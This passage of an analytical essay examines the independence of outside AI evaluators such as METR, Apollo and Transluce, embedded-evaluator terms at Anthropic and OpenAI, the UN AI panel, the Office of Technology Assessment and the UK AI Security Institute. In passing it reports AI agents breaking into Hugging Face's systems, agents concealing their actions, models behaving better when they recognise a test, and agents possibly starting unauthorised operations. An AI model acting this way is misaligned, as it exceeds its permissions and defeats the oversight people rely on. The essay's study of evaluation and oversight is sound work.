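- **Recent and future jobs.** The checklist asks only about simultaneous employment. According to Bak-Coleman, one person credited in METR's report on several companies had recently left OpenAI, and a coauthor of Transluce's report on GPT-4o had earlier been a consultant to OpenAI. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was discussing a job there.
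- **Competitors.** AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake in it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor to control it. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- **Access to the next model.** An evaluator may soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back.
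- **Donors' investments.** An evaluator does not have to say whether its donors own shares in AI companies.

The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover most of these, but only if the evaluator interprets it broadly, and a checklist is meant to avoid relying on that interpretation. In the case of the job talks, METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own report. METR had told readers more than the checklist asked for, but it had not kept the person involved in the talks off the project.

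Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could do the same. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company works and leave the conclusions about OpenAI to others. The problem of future access is harder, because disclosure can't guarantee that an evaluator will be invited back.

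The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, goes further. It calls for evaluators that frontier AI companies do not own or govern and that do no other significant business with those companies. It also calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but does not specify who should provide it. The letter does not make clear whether a minority stake, like the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire, would count as ownership.

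A public body may eventually set the rules instead. The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. But METR has a small contract to advise the same office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so even then evaluators would not be fully separate from those who set their rules.

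### Are the evaluators part of the industry?

Bak-Coleman's broader criticism would still apply even if AEF-1 had no loopholes. In November 2026 he mapped the connections among AI companies, wealthy donors, charities and the forum's members. He found that the billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organization, Guidelight, had worked on policy at OpenAI and then run the AI program at Longview Philanthropy.

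Bak-Coleman doubts that putting a nonprofit between a company and its examiner removes the company's influence. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the money came through a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He thinks public perception matters too, because oversight that people do not trust has little legitimacy.

The oil comparison is effective but goes somewhat further than the evidence. The best research on industry funding, including the Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman cites, compares studies that companies sponsored directly with studies they did not. Nobody has measured how much influence remains when the money comes from a foundation whose founder once invested in the company. The map also does not compare these evaluators' findings with those of anyone less connected.

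METR has published at least one conclusion that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed, which is some evidence that METR does not simply reassure the companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

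Shared donors and careers are more likely to influence which questions evaluators ask. If most evaluators come from the same companies and charities, they may all study whether an AI system could escape human control rather than, say, whether it treats job applicants fairly. Their work could be honest and still leave the public poorly informed about how AI affects job applicants.

METR takes no money from AI companies or their employees, and it considers independent funding crucial to the accuracy of its research. This policy is a good answer to the charge that companies are buying favorable reports, but it does little about the influence of shared opinions.

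They can also point out that some donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given up their financial interest in Anthropic, and that many former employees of AI companies have presumably sold their shares. Bak-Coleman expected this reply and considers it irrelevant, because he is concerned with the structure rather than anyone's intentions. But if critics treat donors who have given up such shares the same as those who have kept them, donors have less reason to give them up. Divestment removes a motive to protect the company's share price, even if the donor's friends still work there.

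A more practical objection is that qualified people are scarce, and those who have trained a large model usually learned how at one of a few companies. A rule that excluded everyone with past ties would leave evaluators who were independent but easier to fool. This is a good argument against automatic recusal but not against disclosure, because an evaluator can report a job from two years ago in one line and still do the work.

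### How far back can a rule go?

METR's ban on donations covers current employees of frontier AI companies, so METR would have to turn down $100 from a junior engineer at Google. But the ban doesn't cover Schmidt Sciences, which is one of METR's donors, even though Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade and was an early investor in Anthropic.

METR has also received grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. One of that fund's donors, Jaan Tallinn, was another early investor in Anthropic. Other money reaches METR through pools run by Longview and the German organization Effektiv Spenden. An AI company employee who gives to such a pool does not choose METR, so the gift is arguably not at the employee's direction even if some of it ends up there. (The Astralis Foundation, another of METR's supporters, closes this gap by refusing such gifts itself.)

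Nearly every donor has at least a distant connection to AI companies. The Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which also support METR, got their fortunes from computers and oil long before modern AI. But any endowment that invests in a broad stock fund now owns part of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. An evaluator that refused money from all such donors would have almost no one left to ask.

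A more workable rule would consider the size of a connection as well as its existence. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of an evaluator's income that comes from donor *i*, and *h*ᵢ the share of that donor's wealth that is in one AI company. The evaluator's exposure to the company is then

*E* = Σ*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.

*E* is the fraction of its income that the evaluator would lose if the company's shares became worthless and every donor cut its gifts in proportion to its losses. An evaluator that got 30 percent of its income from the company's employees, who had 80 percent of their wealth in its shares, would lose 24 percent of its income. If the same 30 percent came from a foundation with 3 percent of its endowment in the company, the evaluator would lose less than 1 percent.

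Few donors would publish their full accounts, but an evaluator would not need them. It could ask anyone who supplies more than 5 percent of its budget, directly or through a pool, whether shares in any AI company make up more than a tenth of their wealth. At most 19 people could supply that much, and the evaluator could publish their answers without revealing anyone's exact wealth. This rule would cover only money, so it would not reveal that a donor's closest friends run an AI company or that one of the evaluator's employees hopes to work at one.

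### The United Nations panel

In 2026 the United Nations had a similar dispute over its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI for governments. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but some work for AI companies. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft.

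Conflicts of interest came up when the UN General Assembly voted on the members of its artificial intelligence panel. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine objected that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The panel began work without settled rules for such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The UN's climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

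The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, in July 2026, named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the report did not include the amounts or conditions of the funding, or declarations of the members' own interests. They did not consider this evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they noted that other scientific bodies do more. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee that reviews confidential declarations.

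On September 21, the panel published its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Four days later, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, 2026). The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest following the newspaper's investigation, eleven weeks after Tucker and colleagues had publicly asked for full declarations.

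The brief was critical of OpenAI. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal what they do. Any influence the donors had probably did not protect the company.

The choice of subjects is a more reasonable concern, as it is with METR and Transluce. Tucker and colleagues observed that the July report put frontier AI and catastrophic risks first and gave much less space to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. These priorities resembled the research interests of some prominent panel members, though Tucker and colleagues did not doubt those members' integrity. Declarations of interest would not explain such a choice, so they also asked the panel to publish how it selects and ranks topics. They proposed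 that countries pay into a common pool instead of earmarking their contributions, to limit the influence of any one government.

Tucker and colleagues made these criticisms in Tech Policy Press, which noted below the article that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. The article also disclosed that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

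## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for access. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company, ideally with access close to an employee's. METR has a team at Anthropic, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have agreements with OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see much that outsiders cannot, but the companies decide whom to admit, what to show them and how long they stay.

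### What testing from outside misses

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4, and they tested GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. They could learn a good deal about the model this way but little about how the company used it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, including whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. According to Apollo, the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could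 not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but its argument is sound regardless of who does the evaluating.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and found a difference from the public version that no outsider could have seen. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

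### The terms at each company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on September 12.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and a place to work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

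A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four narrower projects:

- Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions.
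- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research and Transluce have published the most detail about their terms at OpenAI, in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
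|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, data and records |
| Payment | None for its autumn assessment, but free tokens | Transluce: none, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | No company veto | Both will publish reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
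| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on what they removed | Both can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms on access are clearly better than OpenAI's. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though he welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. But Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal could embarrass OpenAI.

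The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because studying models before release is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish only what it learns about released ones. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful if the committee acts on them.

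Apollo has accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable in that one engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees can reveal. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

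### Independence of money and independence of access

Even an evaluator with ten years of savings needs access to a model to examine it. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. However, METR's team works on Anthropic's equipment and needs Anthropic's permission to see its systems. Some dependence is hard to avoid, because no company would let visitors take its most valuable secrets away on their laptops. Federal research centers accept a similar trade-off.

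*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Both points are strong. METR's first large assessment at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of work by one person, at a company with several thousand employees. A larger team could examine more, but Anthropic could still end its access.

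METR has described how this dependence affected its work. In February and March 2026, before anyone had promised employee-like access, it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared internal models and private information, and they had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the design of the study and smaller decisions along the way:

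- A company could leave the study without METR telling the public.
- METR had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.
- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

The omissions are rare direct evidence of self-censorship, though they may have been minor and METR stands by its conclusions. The pressure to self-censor existed even though METR took no money from the companies.

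The right to leave silently could also make serious problems look rarer than they are. Suppose a quarter of the companies that join such a study have a serious problem, half of those leave before publication, and everyone else stays. The report would then find the problem at one company in seven instead of one in four, even if every sentence in it were true. Readers could not tell whether a fifth company had joined METR's pilot and left.

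Evaluators can't easily make up for a redacted report by speaking informally. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications. A company would be foolish to admit evaluators without such rules, but the rules leave the public almost entirely dependent on the official reports.

### Have evaluators published unwelcome findings?

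In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR said Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The company had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and within months it had given METR deeper access.

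The pilot study, published the same month, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. All four companies had stayed in the study. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and it kept its access to OpenAI afterward. OpenAI announced its agreement with METR the following month and, as Mowshowitz notes, has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitoring.

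In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. A second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

So companies have responded to criticism by giving METR more access. This is better evidence than a promise, but these findings were not a hard test. In both of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the risk was low. None of the findings forced a company to cancel a profitable model. The companies had also just promised the public more outside scrutiny, so removing METR would have looked very bad. A harder test would be a finding that delayed an important release while a rival was about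 to release its own. This record also covers only METR. Apollo and Transluce have yet to report on their new projects at OpenAI, and a smaller evaluator would be easier to drop.

METR's November assessment also showed how much a company without a veto can keep from the public. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since competitors would want data on how a company speeds up its research. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

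Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about how to combine it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard safety claims that someone could check. In accounting, readers can trust a short verdict because the auditor has applied known rules. AI evaluators are still working out the rules, so other researchers need to see the evidence.

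### Standard terms, accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues described much of this pressure in January 2026, before the new arrangements. They wrote that companies usually give evaluators access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They also proposed several safeguards.

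If every evaluator insisted on standard terms, a company would find it harder to shop around for a lenient one, because none would accept a weaker right to publish. Standard terms would also make it easier to compare evaluators' access. At present, a reader has to read several announcements to learn that METR has wider access at Anthropic than Transluce has at OpenAI.

OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessments already include cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and evaluators. Such periods would address cases like the job talks at Anthropic that Bak-Coleman criticized. The drawback could be serious in so small a field, because a six-month wait might deter a good engineer from ever becoming an evaluator.

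An outside body could accredit evaluators at different levels and in different specialties. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke a careless evaluator's accreditation. It could also ask why an evaluator had accepted a redaction or dropped a claim, which no reader can do now.

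These safeguards mostly act on evaluators. They could be used to punish an evaluator for being too lenient, but not to make a company give a strict one access. An accreditor might even require an evaluator to have more access than the company would give. The safeguards would work much better if companies needed an accredited audit to get something they wanted, such as insurance or a government contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend building audits into government purchasing.

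They also define four levels of assurance, so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the first level. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to be a step toward the second level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

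The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding, which had more than 200 signatures by the time Transluce updated its list, calls for companies to give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Anthropic comes close to this, but OpenAI does not. The letter also calls for companies to embed several organizations with different views and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI, with its four agreements, comes closer to this than Anthropic does. Transluce's right to take concerns directly to the board's safety committee fits the letter's condition that evaluators have prompt and unfiltered contact with a company's board.

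The letter does least to limit companies' power to end access. Its signatories say companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, but the protections they name are against lawsuits and loss of funding. A company could still decline to invite an evaluator back and say it had new priorities. Transluce's published terms mention plans for a second, fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. A contract could reduce the pressure on evaluators to avoid unflattering conclusions by guaranteeing access for two or three years and requiring the company to give public reasons for ending it early. Evaluators would still feel that pressure as the end of the contract approached.

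Even guaranteed access would not ensure that anyone used the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or their findings have little influence on development decisions.

### What companies must do by promise or by law

The main commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed it in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, a month after that deadline.

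The accord is voluntary, and promising to hire an auditor does not guarantee that the auditor will see much. OpenAI already presents its agreements with the four evaluators as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, although Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks. A company could also hire a large accounting firm with little experience of testing AI models. Still, the public deadline makes it easier to notice a company that does nothing.

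The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. A company that signs its safety chapter must have a powerful model tested independently unless the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The company still chooses the evaluator, and the tests concern its models more than how it runs its business.

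The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, applies whether or not a company signs the code. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts do not depend on the company's goodwill to be let back in. But this power only covers investigations of particular models and does not place anyone permanently inside the company.

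### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Bak-Coleman thinks the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants influenced the idea. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have the right to work alongside staff for long periods, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating US nuclear power plant. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them free office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei promised METR almost exactly the same thing. But a plant's owner cannot withdraw access after a bad report, and employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The owner also pays for inspections through compulsory fees, much as AI companies would pay for evaluators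 under a levy.

National bank examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site all year. A senior examiner who has overseen a bank generally has to wait a year before taking a job there. Under the rules for bank examiners, the person from METR who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment would probably have had to stop working on it.

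AI evaluators can publish their findings, which is one advantage they have over bank examiners. Examiners' reports are confidential because a frank warning about a weak bank might cause customers to withdraw their money. The public learns much more about Anthropic from METR than about a bank from its examiner. The nuclear commission, however, publishes most of its inspection reports, with security matters the main exception, so inspectors with a legal right of access can also report publicly.

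Examiners with a right of access can still grow too close to the people they examine. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, found that its staff were too deferential to banks. The problems examiners find may also go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

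## Government money: the Office of Technology Assessment and the AI security institutes

The government gives bank examiners and nuclear inspectors their right of entry, and it could also pay for research on AI safety. Tax revenue doesn't depend on one company's profits or a few donors' beliefs. A legislature can pay for work that interests neither companies nor philanthropists and, unlike a charity, can require a company to hand over a model.

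But a publicly funded research body depends on whoever controls its budget. Ministers may want their country's AI industry to grow or have staked their reputations on a policy, and an election can replace them with people who want something else. A government tester without legal powers also needs the companies' goodwill, as a private one does. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and prefer not to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and act quickly.

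### A board split evenly between the parties

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that US congressional committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment so that it would have its own experts. The office produced about 750 reports and papers over the next 23 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. One of the last was its 1995 history of the Pentagon's research centers.

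Congress wrote the law to keep either party from controlling the office. Three senators and three representatives from each party sat on its board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. The board chose a director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. Neither the director nor the deputy could hold another job. Federal agencies had to give the office information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas.

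A separate council of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies could review the office's findings if the board asked. Drafts also went through peer review. The reports laid out options and their likely effects without recommending one, which made it harder to accuse the office of lobbying. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, finished reports went to Congress and the public at the same time, so a committee that had asked for a study could not keep it from the public.

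The choice of questions was less balanced. Most requests had to come through a committee chair, who belonged to the majority party. A senior member of the minority could ask for a study, but the chair had to submit the request. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, so an evenly divided board often supervised studies of questions that Democrats had chosen. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting it, which partly offset the imbalance.

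### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government. On July 27, 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed to end the office's funding, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

The official reasons for the closure were cost and duplication. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, said other congressional agencies could do the same studies. He called the closure "legislative rightsizing", though he also said the office had done a good job. The office cost about $22 million a year, or roughly one dollar in every 70,000 of federal spending, so the saving was largely symbolic. Congress also rejected a proposal from Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, to move most of the analysts to the Congressional Research Service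 at a cost of $15 million.

The wish to cut spending explains why the office closed in 1995, but not why it closed completely while the agencies that were supposed to take over its work survived. Part of the reason is that the office was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often came well after Congress had made its decision. But this complaint and the one about duplication were both old. In 1979 a Democratic senator, Jim Sasser, was already passing on colleagues' accusations that the studies were mediocre and gathered dust in a warehouse, yet Congress kept paying for them for another 16 years.

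Resentment of particular findings is the explanation most relevant to funder influence. In 1984 the office published a study by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, that was skeptical of President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one division of the office of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan above objective analysis. Experts from the missile defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the study's accuracy. The office's director, John Gibbons, then asked three outside analysts to review it. They praised the study and told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered all three unsympathetic to missile defense. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms was still calling the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

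The office stayed open for eleven years after this dispute, including more than two with a Republican Senate and a Republican president, and its budget, adjusted for inflation, did not peak until 1992. So the missile study did not by itself cause the office to close. It probably helped persuade many Republicans that the office was against them, and when they needed something to cut, the office had few defenders in their party. The study could have mattered in this way even if no one mentioned it in 1995. But the evidence is indirect, and a new majority that wanted to shrink Congress might well have closed a small, slow agency even if it had never offended anyone.

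The board's even split may also have left the office without a protector. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons said, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The board could defend a report but did not control the office's funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so the director's term, the board and the subpoena power still existed in law 25 years later, with nobody to use them. The House included $6 million for the office in a 2019 bill, but the final act left it out.

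The replacements did much less of this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. The institute is a directorate of a government ministry and has no statute of its own. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four of its experts were tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

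In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Only three of the philanthropic funders on Manifund's list expected to give that much (about $160 million) in 2026, although the announcement did not say how many years the money had to last.

Access to models is a bigger problem. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026, Kelly described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but note that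 it has no legal power to make companies cooperate (*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

Members of Parliament asked the government about such powers twice in 2025, and both times ministers answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). That policy is reasonable for a hospital's scheduling software, but it doesn't help anyone examine a model before its developer releases it. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of these powers among ten gaps in British policy.

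The October package that gave the institute its £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A month earlier, the same two companies had reportedly been withholding models from the institute. Nothing suggests that the credits came with conditions about testing, but ministers counting on a large gift have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the donor, even when their own testers want one.

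### Safety becomes security

In February 2025 the government renamed the organization the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle (2025)). The government also said in its announcement that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that using frontier AI in national security carries serious risks of its own.

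A Conservative government had founded the institute, and Labour had been in office for seven months when it changed the name. The institute's main work seems to have changed less than its name. It kept testing models before release, and in July 2025 it launched its largest program on alignment, a subject that a minister concerned only with crime would be unlikely to choose. But announcing that a public body will leave a subject alone still has an effect, because a researcher who studies whether AI treats job applicants fairly now knows not to apply.

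The AI Security Institute has also studied subjects that companies have less reason to publicize. It ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, and it measured how quickly open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the leading closed models that companies sell access to. The institute reported that recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

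### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute's Alignment Project gives researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and sometimes computing power as well. It began with £15 million, later added £12 million, and has awarded its first 60 grants. A government runs the project, with backing from both public and private sources, including the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

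OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is roughly a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the added £12 million. Losing it would hurt the project but not close it. The companies' combined share must be higher, but it can't be calculated from what they have published. Some of their support is also in kind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic provided computing resources at the launch.

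OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. This is believable for the first grants, because outside experts had already reviewed the proposals and the money mainly let the fund approve more of them. Influence on later rounds is harder to rule out, since the institute's staff will presumably want OpenAI to give again. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, is also one of the expert advisers who guide the project's direction, a role he held before OpenAI contributed. It would be foolish for an alignment research fund to exclude everyone with such ties, but it could keep advisers from discussing work that bears on their own companies.

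Another backer, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a British public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both positions. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to handle. If Clifford had to leave the room whenever AI came up, he would miss much of the agency's work.

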